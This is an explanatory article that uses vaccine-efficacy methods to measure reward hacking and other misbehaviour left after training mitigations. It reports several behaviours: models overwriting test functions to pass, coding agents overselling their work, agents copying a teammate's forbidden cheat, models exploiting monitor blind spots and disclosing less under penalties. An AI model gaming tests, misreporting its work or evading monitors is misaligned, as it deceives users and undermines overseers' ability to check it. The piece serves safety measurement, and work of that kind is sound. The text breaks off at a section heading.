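# Measuring Residual Misbehaviour After Partly Effective Training Mitigations

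## What a residual misbehaviour rate measures

AI developers train their models to avoid bad behaviour, such as cheating on a task or misleading a user. The training usually makes the behaviour rarer without ending it. A residual misbehaviour rate is the share of cases in which the model still misbehaves after this training. Developers need this rate to decide whether a model is fit for release, and outsiders need it to judge that decision.

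### Reward hacking and the training against it

Much of the training of current models uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The score is usually a proxy for something harder to measure. Passing automated tests, for instance, is a proxy for working code, as Rogero (2026) notes in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the intended task. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, split the idea into two conditions: the developers or users did not intend the action, and the action scores highly.

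*Steering RL Training* gives a simple example. Researchers gave Qwen3-4B, a small language model, programming problems from Leetcode and told it that a function called run_tests() would check its solutions. They deliberately left a loophole that let the model replace this function with its own version. A replacement that does nothing lets every solution pass. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. It discovered the loophole within about 80 to 100 training steps, and the finished models exploited it in about 79% of their answers to evaluation problems.

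Misalignment is a wider term than reward hacking. It covers any behaviour of a model that goes against what its developers and users want, whether or not a score is involved. Examples include deceiving a user and disabling the software that monitors the model. Reward hacking matters partly because it can lead to other misaligned behaviour. Rogero recounts a finding by the AI company Anthropic that learning to reward hack drastically raised a model's rates of deception and of sabotaging safety research. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) starts from the related finding that models trained further on insecure computer code praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

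A mitigation is a change to training meant to make such behaviour rarer. Two common ones rely on a monitor, which is a program or second model that inspects each attempt during training and flags the hacks. The developer can penalise flagged attempts by taking away reward, so that training pushes the model away from them, or screen them out, so that the model does not learn from them.

In inoculation prompting, the developer instead changes the training instructions to tell the model that the hack is permitted, or even to ask for it. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, added lines such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case" to the training prompts and removed them after training. They hypothesised that a model trained this way would not learn to hack without being asked.

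Other mitigations train the model on good examples. A developer can add benign data to the training set to dilute the bad examples, or follow the faulty training with alignment training on helpful, honest and harmless conversations.

### Baseline rate, residual rate and efficacy

The baseline rate, written $r_0$ here, is how often the misbehaviour occurs without the mitigation. The residual rate, $r_1$, is how often it still occurs with the mitigation:

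$$r_0 = \frac{\text{failures without the mitigation}}{\text{cases without the mitigation}}, \qquad r_1 = \frac{\text{failures with the mitigation}}{\text{cases with the mitigation}}$$

Any rate that a developer computes from a finite number of cases is an estimate, with an uncertainty that depends on the count. Efficacy is the proportional reduction:

$$E = 1 - \frac{r_1}{r_0}$$

The formula comes from vaccine research. In *Study Designs for Evaluating Different Efficacy and Effectiveness Aspects of Vaccines*, Halloran, Struchiner and Longini (1997) write it as 1 minus the relative risk, which is the risk in the vaccinated group divided by the risk in the unvaccinated group.

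In the Leetcode experiment, the baseline rate was 79%. Screening with a perfectly accurate monitor reduced it to 0.9%, an efficacy of 1 − 0.9/79, or about 98.9%. The baseline must come from a model given the same training without the mitigation. The untrained model's rate was 0.09%, counting both hacks and attempts, so using it as the baseline would make the same 0.9% at least a tenfold increase and give an efficacy of −9 or lower.

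Efficacy alone also doesn't show how often a model still misbehaves. A mitigation with 99% efficacy reduces a baseline rate of 79% to 0.79%, and a baseline rate of 0.1% to 0.001%. The first model still fails almost 800 times as often as the second, so an efficacy figure is of little use without the baseline or residual rate.

### Unit, inputs and definition of failure

A rate also needs a unit. For an AI model, the unit may be a turn (one reply), a task, or a run (one complete attempt at a task, which may contain hundreds of turns). In a 1930s whooping cough vaccine study described by Halloran and colleagues, the choice of unit changed the estimated efficacy as well as the rates. Counting cases per year of observation gave an efficacy of 0.85. Among children known to have been exposed at home, 29 of 83 vaccinated and 143 of 160 unvaccinated children fell ill, an efficacy of 0.61.

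The mix of inputs matters at least as much. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by the research organisation Transluce, examined about 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, which are models that write and run code with some independence. One behaviour it looked for was overselling, where an agent leaves the user believing that its work is more complete or better verified than the record supports. A language model judged every session against the same written rubric and found overselling in 34.7% of sessions from SWE-chat, a public dataset, and in 5.7% of sessions from Transluce's internal use.

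Those figures count every instance, however mild. The rates drop to 1.8% and 0.1% if only cases with flagrant conduct or serious consequences count. So one could quote either 34.7% or 0.1% as "the rate of overselling by coding agents", and both would be real measurements.

Different definitions of failure can give different rates for the same set of runs. In the Leetcode experiment, another 14% of answers solved the problem correctly but also overwrote the test function. Counting those attempts raises the rate from 79% to about 93%. *Incident-Arena* (2026), which tests agents on repair tasks, makes the choice explicit by defining three categories, each with its own rate. It gives each run a suspicion score between 0 and 1. A run is an attempt if it scores at least 0.3, an exploit if it scores at least 0.85, and a successful exploit if it scores at least 0.85 and also earned the reward.

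Evaluators also choose whether to judge what an agent did or what it submitted. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) uses both types of detector and warns that they can disagree. For example, an agent that rewrites a test while working and then submits honest code has broken a rule against tampering with tests, even though the submitted code is fine.

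Some published rates are not shares of failed runs. In one of the eight settings that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built, a customer service model has instructions to give each customer a link for rating the conversation. The researchers measure how often it omits the link with hostile customers and subtract how often it does so with friendly ones. The resulting percentage is sensible, but nobody can single out a particular conversation as the failure.

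### Counts without a denominator

Public lists of incidents lack the denominator needed to calculate a misbehaviour rate. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* presents 3,607 user reports of misbehaving AI agents. The compilers collected them from public posts on sites such as GitHub and Hacker News and used a language model to sort them into categories. The reports are unverified, and nobody knows how many agent runs they came from. They could have come from ten million runs or ten billion, and the failure rate would be a thousand times lower in the second case.

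The percentages on the site are shares of reports. The classifier rated 121 reports, or 3.4%, as severe, but the share of failures that are severe may differ, because people probably have more reason to post about a deleted database than about a skipped test. The counts also depend on how failure is defined. The project's essay of the same title describes the collection as over three thousand examples of reward hacking, using a broad definition that includes over-eagerness, where an agent overrides permissions or safeguards to finish a job. The classifier labelled only 217 reports "reward hacking". A more selective list from the evaluation organisation METR, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, has 44 entries in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention. Like the site, it does not give the number of runs.

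Vaccine safety monitoring has long had this problem. In the United States, anyone can report a health problem after a vaccination to a national system. According to the CDC's *About the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)*, these reports usually cannot show how often a problem occurs, because the number of people vaccinated is usually unavailable and media attention changes how many people report. The agency instead uses the system as an early warning of rare or unexpected events. Incident collections seem well suited to the same use, because they can alert researchers to a type of failure that no test was designed to detect.

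### From a rate to a number of failures

A rate that looks negligible may not be once a model is in wide use. Suppose a model fails in a fraction $r$ of its runs, and suppose that the runs are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on any other. Over $n$ runs the expected number of failures is $n$ times $r$. For the chance of at least one failure, start with the chance of none. A single run is clean with probability $1-r$, so all $n$ are clean with probability $(1-r)^n$, and

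$$P(\text{at least one failure}) = 1-(1-r)^n$$

With a residual rate of 0.01%, or one run in 10,000, the results are:

| Runs | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | practically 100% |

A developer who tries 1,000 runs will therefore most likely see no failures, while a million users with one run each will produce about a hundred. Growth in use can also cancel the reduction in failures from a mitigation. A mitigation with 90% efficacy cuts the expected number of failures to a tenth, but a tenfold increase in runs restores the original number.

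The formula also applies within a single run, with turns in place of runs, which helps explain why efficacy depends on whether it is measured per turn or per run. If a mitigation lowers the failure rate per turn from 10% to 1%, its efficacy per turn is 90%. But in runs of 50 independent turns, the share with at least one failure falls from 99.5% to 39.5%, so the efficacy per run is only 60%.

The formula assumes independence, which can be badly wrong for agents that work together. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by a cheat that their instructions forbade. Among agents working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record. Not every model was susceptible (Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test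 in all 84 of its cases), but for those that were, a rate measured on agents working alone would be the wrong $r$ to use in the formula for a team.

When runs are dependent, the expected number of failures is still $n$ times $r$, provided $r$ is the average rate over those runs, but the chance of at least one failure can be very different. For example, 10,000 runs might share a hidden flaw, so that all of them fail with probability 0.01% and otherwise none do. The expected number of failures is still one, but the chance of seeing any failure is 0.01%, compared with 63% for independent runs with the same failure rate.

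### Average rate, worst context and expected harm

The $r$ in these formulas is an average over contexts, a context being everything about the situation a model faces: the prompt, the tools, the task and the surrounding text. If context $c$ makes up a share $w_c$ of all use, and the model fails there at rate $r_c$, the average rate is

$$\bar{r} = \sum_c w_c\, r_c$$

The rate in the worst context is the largest of the $r_c$, and it can be far above the average. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation. On standard test questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. When the researchers added an instruction to write the answer inside a code template, 22.3% were. If 1% of requests in real use had that template and the rest resembled the standard questions, the average rate would be about 0.6% at most. That average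 would describe the model's traffic as a whole, but a customer whose software puts every request into such a template would see a rate of about 22%.

Neither number takes account of how bad the failures are. The definitions in the European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission's *Article 3* page reproduces, make risk a combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. In the simplest version, each kind of failure $k$ has a rate $r_k$ and a severity $s_k$, and the expected harm per case is

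$$H = \sum_k r_k\, s_k$$

A mitigation's effect on the overall misbehaviour rate can differ greatly from its effect on harm, as Transluce's figures for SWE-chat illustrate. Overselling was present but not severe in 32.9% of sessions and severe in 1.8%. If, for illustration, a severe case did 100 times the harm of a non-severe one, severe cases would account for about 85% of the harm. A mitigation that halved only the non-severe cases would have an efficacy of 47% on the overall rate but would remove about 8% of the harm. One that halved only the severe cases would have an efficacy below 3% but would remove 42% of the harm. The second mitigation would remove more harm than the first as long as a severe case did more than about 18 times the harm of a non-severe one.

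## Two ways a mitigation can be partly effective

If a mitigation reduces failures equally in every turn, an efficacy of 90% per turn can mean an efficacy of only 60% per run, as in the earlier example of 50-turn runs. But a mitigation could achieve the same average reduction by making 90% of runs completely safe and leaving the other 10% unchanged, in which case its efficacy per run would be 90%. A developer who knows only the average residual rate can't tell these cases apart, and so can't predict how many users will eventually see a failure.

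### Leaky and all-or-nothing protection

Vaccine researchers have worked on this problem since the 1980s. Edlefsen (2014), in *Leaky Vaccines Protect Highly Exposed Recipients at a Lower Rate*, calls a vaccine leaky if it lowers the risk of infection at each exposure by the same proportion for everyone. An all-or-none vaccine protects some people completely and does nothing for the rest. If each person is exposed exactly once, a leaky vaccine that halves the risk prevents as many infections as an all-or-none vaccine that protects half of its recipients. With repeated exposure, the leaky vaccine prevents fewer infections because each exposure puts every recipient at risk again.

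This research is about vaccines, and applying it to trained AI models is an inference by analogy. A context corresponds to a vaccinated person, a run in that context to an exposure, and a failure to an infection. A leaky mitigation lowers the chance of failure by the same factor in every context, but never to zero. An all-or-nothing mitigation eliminates failure in some contexts and has no effect in the others.

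Suppose developers have trained a coding agent not to tamper with tests. With leaky protection, it would tamper a tenth as often as before in every project. With all-or-nothing protection, it might never tamper in most projects but do so as often as before in a few, perhaps those written in a language missing from the training data. Conditional misalignment, in which misbehaviour appears only when the input contains certain cues, looks more like the all-or-nothing case.

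### Repeated runs in one context

Let $p$ be the chance of failure in one run without the mitigation, $e$ the efficacy per run, and $k$ the number of runs in the same context. Assume for now that runs are independent and that $p$ is the same in every context. Without the mitigation, the chance of at least one failure in $k$ runs is $1-(1-p)^k$.

A leaky mitigation lowers the chance of failure in each run to $(1-e)p$. Putting this in place of $p$ gives

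$$P_{\text{leaky}}(k) = 1-\bigl(1-(1-e)p\bigr)^k$$

With an all-or-nothing mitigation, a share $e$ of contexts never produce a failure. The remaining share, $1-e$, behave as if the mitigation did not exist. So

$$P_{\text{all-or-nothing}}(k) = (1-e)\bigl(1-(1-p)^k\bigr)$$

Middleton, Eales and colleagues (2026), in *Incorporating vaccine effects into epidemiological models*, derive the same two formulas for infections. With $e = 0.9$ and $p = 0.1$, they give:

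| Runs in one context | No mitigation | Leaky | All-or-nothing | Efficacy against any failure, leaky | Efficacy against any failure, all-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 1% | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 65% | 9.6% | 6.5% | 85% | 90% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 63% | 10% | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 10% | almost 0% | 90% |

The expected number of failures is still the same for both mitigations, at $k(1-e)p$, or one failure per 100 runs. Across 1,000 contexts with 100 runs each, both leave about 1,000 failures. Under the leaky mitigation, these are spread over about 634 contexts, most of which have one or two. Under the all-or-nothing mitigation, they all occur in about 100 contexts, with around ten failures in each.

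The falling efficacy in the leaky column is easy to misread as weakening protection. Middleton and colleagues give the example of a leaky vaccine that cuts the risk per exposure by 70%, for a disease that infects unvaccinated people in 10% of exposures. Measured by the share of people ever infected, its efficacy is 60% after ten exposures and 48% after twenty, even though its protection per exposure has not changed. An AI developer who tracked the share of customers who have ever seen a failure could make the same mistake, because the mitigation would seem to get worse every month even if the model stayed the same.

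Another measure is how often the next run fails in contexts that have had no failure so far. For a leaky mitigation this rate stays at 1%, an efficacy of 90%, however many runs have gone before. For an all-or-nothing mitigation the rate falls with more runs, because unprotected contexts fail and are excluded. After 20 clean runs, the chance that the next one fails is about 0.13%, an apparent efficacy of 98.7%. A clean record in a particular context is therefore good evidence that the context is safe if protection is all-or-nothing, but no evidence if protection is leaky and the baseline rate is the same everywhere.

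Epidemiologists usually regard all-or-nothing protection as the better kind. Lee, Nande and colleagues (2025), in *Vaccine failure mode determines population-level impact of vaccination campaigns during epidemics*, simulated epidemics with both kinds of vaccine and found that, at equal efficacy, the all-or-nothing vaccine always prevented at least as many infections as the leaky one. In one scenario, with 90% of people vaccinated and an efficacy of 50%, 27% of the population caught the disease with the all-or-nothing vaccine and 41% with the leaky one. Their simulations assume that people are immune after infection, so each person is counted at most once, but a model can fail repeatedly in the same context. Compared with leaky protection of equal efficacy, all-or-nothing protection then reduces the number of contexts with a failure but not the number of failures, and a customer whose work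 falls in an unprotected context gets no benefit from the mitigation.

### Telling the two apart

A tester who runs each context only once can't tell which kind of protection a mitigation gives. In the worked example, a randomly chosen context has a 1% chance of failing on its first run under either kind. A tester who runs 10,000 contexts once each should expect about 100 failures in both cases, with the same random variation around that number. Adding more contexts doesn't help, because the results would still have the same distribution under both kinds.

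A second run in each context distinguishes the two kinds of protection. Under leaky protection, both runs fail with probability $0.01 \times 0.01$, or in about one context out of 10,000. Under all-or-nothing protection, the context must be unprotected and both runs must then fail, which happens with probability $0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1$, or in about ten contexts out of 10,000.

Retesting contexts where the model has already failed takes fewer runs to tell the two apart. If protection is leaky, the next run there fails with probability 1%, as it would in any other context. If protection is all-or-nothing, the earlier failure means that the context is unprotected, so the next run fails with the baseline probability of 10%. Over 50 further runs in one such context, the chance of no more failures is about 61% under leaky protection and 0.5% under all-or-nothing protection.

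Vaccine researchers can rarely do this because, as Lee and colleagues point out, it would require exposing people to the disease repeatedly and tracking each exposure. As a result, they usually don't know how a vaccine fails. AI developers can run the same prompt many times, but many safety benchmarks use each prompt only once or a few times. Broadwater (2026) notes in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* that a single-sample test cannot distinguish a model that always refuses a harmful request from one that refuses the first time and sometimes complies later.

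Repeated runs are informative only if the tester keeps the results for each prompt separate. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) ran every prompt 100 times at each of several temperature settings, which control how random a model's output is. The failure rate rose from about 5.5% at temperature 0 to about 7.6% at temperature 1. These rates are averages over all prompts, so 5.5% could mean that every prompt failed 5.5% of the time or that 5.5% of the prompts failed every time.

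*PersistBench* (2026) offers a better view of how failures spread across prompts. One of its tests concerns models that bring stored facts about a user into conversations where they don't belong. It gives the share of prompts with at least one failure in one, two and three samples. If a model's failures all came from prompts that fail every time, this share would stay the same as samples were added. If every prompt were equally risky, a one-sample rate of $q$ would grow to $1-(1-q)^3$. The last column here shows that second prediction:

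| Model | One sample | Three samples | Three samples if all prompts were equally risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (High) | 1.5% | 4.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 7.5% | 17.5% | 20.9% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 32.0% | 59.0% | 68.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 33.5% | 59.5% | 70.6% |

All four models are between the two extremes and closer to equal risk, but with only three samples, the uncertainty is large. For Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the interval around 17.5% runs from 12% to 23%, which includes the prediction for equal risk.

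These numbers also don't show that any mitigation was leaky, because there is no baseline to compare them with. Suppose that before the mitigation a model always failed in 10% of contexts and never failed in the others. A leaky mitigation with 90% efficacy would leave it failing in 10% of runs in those contexts and nowhere else. An all-or-nothing mitigation with the same efficacy would leave the same pattern if the model had originally failed in 10% of runs in every context. To tell the two apart, a tester has to run the model without the mitigation repeatedly in the same contexts.

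AI developers have an advantage here over vaccine researchers, who can't observe the same person both vaccinated and unvaccinated. Vaccine researchers have to infer from group data how much people differ in their underlying risk and in their response to the vaccine. *Competing Heterogeneities in Vaccine Effectiveness Estimation* (Nikas, Ahmed and Zarnitsyna, 2023) simulated both kinds of difference at once and measured efficacy by comparing infection rates among people not yet infected. Differences in underlying risk pushed measured efficacy down over time, while differences in response pushed it up. The upward effect offset a median of 29% of the downward effect, but the share ranged from below 10% to above 100%.

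### Mixed protection

Nikas and colleagues call leaky and all-or-nothing protection edge cases, useful for theory but unlikely to describe a real vaccine. A mitigation, too, might work very well in some contexts, moderately in others and barely at all in a few. Let $\alpha$ be the proportion of failures that it prevents in a given context, with an average of $e$ over all contexts. The chance of at least one failure in a randomly chosen context is then

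$$P_{\text{mixed}}(k) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[1-\bigl(1-(1-\alpha)p\bigr)^k\Bigr]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over contexts.

A common choice for the spread of $\alpha$ is a beta distribution, a family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1. Middleton and colleagues describe it by its mean, here $e$, and a shape parameter $c$, so its variance is $e(1-e)/(c+1)$. When $c$ is very large, all contexts have nearly the same protection and the mitigation is leaky. When $c$ is close to 0, nearly all contexts have either full protection or none.

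With the same average efficacy of 90%, baseline rate of 10% and 100 runs per context as before, about 51% of contexts have at least one failure when $c = 10$, and about 26% do when $c = 1$. Both values lie between the 10% under all-or-nothing protection and the 63% under leaky protection.

That holds for every mixture with the same average, as White, Griffin and colleagues (2010) proved for infections in *Heterogeneity in malaria exposure and vaccine response*. The chance of at least one failure, plotted against $\alpha$, is a curve that bends downwards. Averaging over points on this curve gives a value no higher than the curve's height at the average $\alpha$, which is the leaky result. The curve also lies on or above the straight line joining its two ends, so the average is no lower than the line's height at the average $\alpha$, which is the all-or-nothing result. If the baseline rate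 is the same everywhere, a developer who knows that rate and the average efficacy can therefore bound the share of contexts that will have at least one failure, without knowing how protection varies.

Lee and colleagues use a simpler mixture with only two groups. A mitigation reduces risk by a proportion $\varepsilon_L$ for a share $\varepsilon_A$ of recipients and gives the rest no protection. The overall efficacy is $\varepsilon_A \varepsilon_L$. If a mitigation prevented 94.7% of failures in 95% of contexts and none in the remaining 5%, its average efficacy would again be 90%. After 100 runs per context, about 44% of contexts would have had at least one failure.

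The mixture also determines how quickly the share of contexts with a failure grows as runs accumulate. In any single context where failure is possible, the chance of a clean record shrinks exponentially with the number of runs, but the average over contexts can shrink much more slowly. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied repeated attempts at mathematical problems and at jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get past a model's safety training. They showed that the slow decline comes from prompts whose chance of success per attempt is close to zero. In the beta example with $c = 1$, going from 100 to 1,000 runs per context raises the share of contexts with a failure from 26% to only about 41%. Under leaky protection, it would rise from 63% to almost 100%.

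A tester can estimate the mixture from repeated runs. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) assumes that each prompt has its own fixed chance of producing the behaviour, called an elicitation probability, and that these chances follow a beta distribution. It then fits the distribution to the number of successes observed on each prompt. A prompt with no successes in ten attempts is still treated as having a small, unknown chance of producing the behaviour, rather than no chance. The estimate depends on the beta shape being about right near zero, where a small test provides little evidence.

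### Which kinds of failure get through

Protection can vary between kinds of failure as well as between contexts. A mitigation might stop a coding agent from editing test files but not from writing answers to pass one specific test. Researchers study the same question about vaccines with sieve analysis, which compares the types of virus that infect vaccinated and unvaccinated people. If one type makes up a smaller share of infections among the vaccinated than among the unvaccinated, the vaccine may have blocked that type and let others through.

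The method can help explain why an intervention is only partly effective. *Evaluating the dependence of a non-leaky intervention's partial efficacy* (Edlefsen, 2012) reanalysed RV144, a Thai trial of an HIV vaccine with an estimated efficacy of 31%. At one position in the virus's outer protein, the vaccine matched only one of several variants. Edlefsen estimated that if the vaccine had worked against every variant at that position, about a quarter of the infected vaccine recipients would have escaped infection, raising the efficacy to about 50%. The rest of the shortfall came from people in whom the vaccine had not taken effect. The evidence was modest, since the analysis had only 109 infections and a standard exact test gave a p-value of 0.089, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

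Edlefsen's model allows for what he calls replacement failures, in which a person whom the vaccine protects from one type of virus later catches another. Similarly, a coding agent that training has stopped from editing tests may write a fake solution in a run where it would otherwise have edited them. The mitigation would then have high efficacy against test editing but little or none against reward hacking overall. The model also assumes that the vaccine never causes an infection that would not have happened without it. Developers can't assume the same of training, since penalising one hack might teach a model a new one.

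Differences in exposure can make a leaky mitigation look like a sieve. In a hypothetical set of 900 short sessions of one turn each and 100 long sessions of 100 turns each, failures in short sessions are always skipped tests, and failures in long sessions are always deleted files. The baseline failure rate is 10% per turn, and a leaky mitigation removes 90% of failures of each kind.

| | Sessions with skipped tests | Sessions with deleted files |
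|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 90 | 100 |
| With mitigation | 9 | 63 |
| Apparent efficacy | 90% | 37% |

The mitigation is equally effective against both behaviours, but it looks far less effective against file deletion, only because file deletion occurs in sessions with more chances to fail. Edlefsen's 2014 paper shows that the same thing happens in vaccine trials when people at high risk also tend to meet different types of virus than people at low risk do. Edlefsen concludes that the times and types of infections are generally not enough to tell whether a vaccine works better against some types or in some people, but expects the usual methods to be roughly right in many trials.

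Someone testing an AI model can easily fix this by counting turns. In the example, expected deletions fall from 1,000 to 100 over the same 10,000 turns, which gives the correct efficacy of 90%. Vaccine trials usually have no record of exposures. Collections of AI incidents also lack this record, and they leave out sessions without failures. Edlefsen warns particularly against methods that look only at infected people, because those data can't show whether the groups differed in risk to begin with.

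### Stacked mitigations

Developers often combine mitigations. If one prevents a proportion $e_1$ of failures and another a proportion $e_2$, together they leave a share of $(1-e_1)(1-e_2)$ only if the second is as effective against the failures the first misses as it is against failures in general. In that case, two mitigations with 90% efficacy would leave 1% of the original failures.

Contexts where both mitigations are weak break that condition. Let $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ be the protection that the two mitigations give in a particular context. If their effects multiply within each context, and the baseline rate is the same everywhere, the share of failures that remains is

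$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(1-\alpha_1)(1-\alpha_2)\bigr] = (1-e_1)(1-e_2) + \operatorname{Cov}(\alpha_1,\alpha_2)$$

The covariance is positive when the mitigations tend to be weak in the same contexts. It is zero if either of them is leaky, because a leaky mitigation gives the same protection everywhere. For two all-or-nothing mitigations with 90% efficacy, the share of failures that remains can be anything from 0%, if their gaps never overlap, to 10%, if their gaps are identical and the second mitigation adds nothing. A correlation of 0.5 between them leaves 5.5% of failures, more than five times the 1% that independent mitigations would leave.

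Mitigations seem likely to share gaps when they share a component. For example, a developer might use one monitor both to penalise hacks and to screen them out of the training data. A kind of hack that the monitor can't recognise would get past both measures. The developer can test for shared gaps by training four versions of a model (with neither mitigation, with each one alone, and with both) and comparing their failure rates.

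*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) applies the same reasoning to whole approaches to alignment. It gives the example of ten safety techniques that each fail with probability 10%, where harm follows only if all ten fail. The chance of harm is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10% if the techniques always fail together.

Dung and Mai then examined seven techniques and asked which of seven conditions would undermine each, such as a model pretending to be aligned during training, or good behaviour in training carrying over badly to new situations. Training on human feedback, training on feedback from another AI, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model are all easy to apply to current models, and they share almost all their weaknesses. Dung and Mai attribute this to the techniques' reliance on the same training process and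 on the assumption that judging an answer is easier than producing one. Two other techniques complemented each other better: debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge, and representation engineering, in which researchers alter a model's internal activity.

Dung and Mai reached these judgements by argument rather than experiment, and describe their analysis as exploratory. A list of shared weaknesses doesn't show how often two techniques would fail together, so it can't be used to calculate the covariance in the formula. It is still a reason to distrust any estimate that multiplies the failure rates of similar training methods.

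### Where the analogy breaks

A person is a natural unit, but the tester decides where one context ends and another begins. Suppose a model fails in 10% of coding runs without a mitigation, and the mitigation gives complete protection in 90% of coding tasks and none in the rest. A tester who treats coding as a single context, and draws a new task for each run, will see 1% of runs fail however long the test goes on, so the mitigation will look leaky. A tester who repeats each task separately will see that it is all-or-nothing. Anyone who calls a mitigation leaky or all-or-nothing therefore needs to specify what counts as the same context. Temperature also affects the result. At temperature 0 a model tends to give similar answers to identical prompts, so protection will tend to look closer to all-or-nothing than it does at higher temperatures.

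Users also choose their contexts, while people rarely seek out infections. With an all-or-nothing mitigation that leaves 10% of contexts unprotected, a user who tries ten contexts at random has a 65% chance of finding at least one that is unprotected. Someone who wants the model to misbehave can then keep using that prompt and share it with others. A business can also build a product around an unprotected prompt by accident. If all use moved into such contexts, the failure rate would return to the baseline of 10% and the efficacy would be zero, although the model had not changed. A purely leaky mitigation leaves no context fully unprotected, but any prompt can still fail if it is repeated enough times.

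The formulas for $k$ runs also require each run to start afresh. Kazdan and colleagues say their method excludes attempts that build on earlier ones, such as when a model revises its code after an error message or an attacker adapts a jailbreak after each refusal. Runs by agents with a memory or a shared record, like the teams in Vaid's experiments, don't start afresh either.

Another difference is that training continues. People who recover from measles are almost always immune afterwards, but a hack that gets past a mitigation during reinforcement learning earns a high score and so becomes more likely. This is how the model in the Leetcode experiment went from almost never hacking to hacking in most of its answers. Even a very small leak can grow during training, so efficacy measured early may not apply to the finished model.

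## What training mitigations leave behind in experiments

In the Leetcode experiment, hacking rose gradually under one mitigation even though the monitor made no mistakes. *Steering RL Training* compared penalties, screening and inoculation prompting with the baseline rate of 79%. For each condition, the researchers trained three models with different random seeds, which fix the chance events in a training run. They then gave every model 113 new problems, ten times each. The function that checks solutions was always called run_tests() in training, but its name varied in the evaluation, so a model could not hack just by repeating a memorised name.

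### Penalties, screening and the accuracy of the monitor

The first monitor ran the full set of real tests and flagged every answer that passed only the model's own version of them. When the researchers removed the reward for flagged answers, hacking fell to about 0%. When they used the same monitor for screening, hacking fell only to 0.9%, although they had expected a perfect monitor to end hacking under both methods.

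They think this happened because the monitor did not flag answers that solved the problem and also overwrote the test function. Those answers still earned reward under screening, so overwriting became more common, and full hacks slowly increased with it. A penalty directly discourages the hack, which may also suppress related habits. Neither method harmed coding ability. With this monitor, both produced models that solved more problems than a model trained with no loophole.

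Developers rarely have a perfect monitor. To imitate a more realistic one, the researchers flipped some of a perfect monitor's verdicts so that it was right 90% or 70% of the time. They also tried a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity) and used the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge.

A monitor's accuracy poorly predicted how much hacking remained. Penalties based on the 90% accurate monitor left an average hacking rate of 15%, while penalties based on the probe, which was only about 80% accurate during training, left a rate of 0%. The judge was about 50% accurate, but most of its errors were false alarms, and it caught roughly 85–95% of hacks. Penalties based on it still kept hacking down, though with a significant loss of coding ability. When the researchers used the judge for screening, two of the three models learned to hack.

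The reward values show how hacking can survive a penalty. An answer earned 0.5 points for correct formatting and 3 more for passing the tests, and a flagged hack lost 3. With the 90% accurate monitor, a hack earned 0.5 when caught and 3.5 when missed, or 0.8 on average. An honest wrong answer earned 0.5, so hacking earned more on average whenever the model could not solve the problem. Before training, the model solved only about 20% of the training problems.

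More generally, suppose that passing the tests is worth $C$, the penalty is $\lambda$, and the monitor misses a share $m$ of hacks. A hack earns less on average than an honest wrong answer only if

$$\lambda > \frac{C}{1-m}$$

With $C = 3$ and $m = 0.1$, the threshold is about 3.3, slightly above the penalty in the experiment. The researchers suggest a penalty of 4, which would lower the average reward for a hack to −0.1. They warn that the higher penalty could damage coding ability more, because the monitor also penalises some answers that are not hacks.

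This calculation assumes that the monitor misses hacks at random, but real monitors have consistent blind spots. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that models can learn to exploit these blind spots even when the monitor is highly accurate. Its experiments use the same kind of test-overwriting loophole, plus a medical chat setting where the model can gain reward by flattery and a biography setting where it can do so by making things up. In the medical and biography settings, better-designed monitors cut hacking from 70–100%, depending on the seed, to 0%. When hacking is penalised, a model may also learn to disclose less instead of hacking less.

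### One method, different trained models

The 15% rate in the Leetcode experiment is an average over three models. Only one of them learned to hack, so it must have hacked in about 45% of its answers. In most runs in the study, hacking either stayed near zero or rose to 40–60%. Across all the monitors, it rose above 20% in four runs with screening and in one with penalties. When the unit is the training run rather than the context, this looks much more like all-or-nothing protection than leaky protection.

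Inoculation prompting also gave very uneven results. Some inoculated models rarely hacked in the evaluation, while others had learned the hack almost completely. The most protective prompt combined an instruction about passing the tests with a description of the loophole, and also reduced coding ability the most.

A residual rate therefore describes one trained model, and the same method can produce models with different rates. Three runs are too few to establish the range. If hacking occurred in one run out of five, three runs would all stay clean about half the time ($0.8^3 \approx 51\%$). *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, a conference paper on the same coding environment, lists variability across training runs as one of the main challenges, alongside imperfect monitoring. A developer who retrains a model with the same method needs to measure the new model, even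 if the old one was clean.

### Safety training that works in chat and fails in agents

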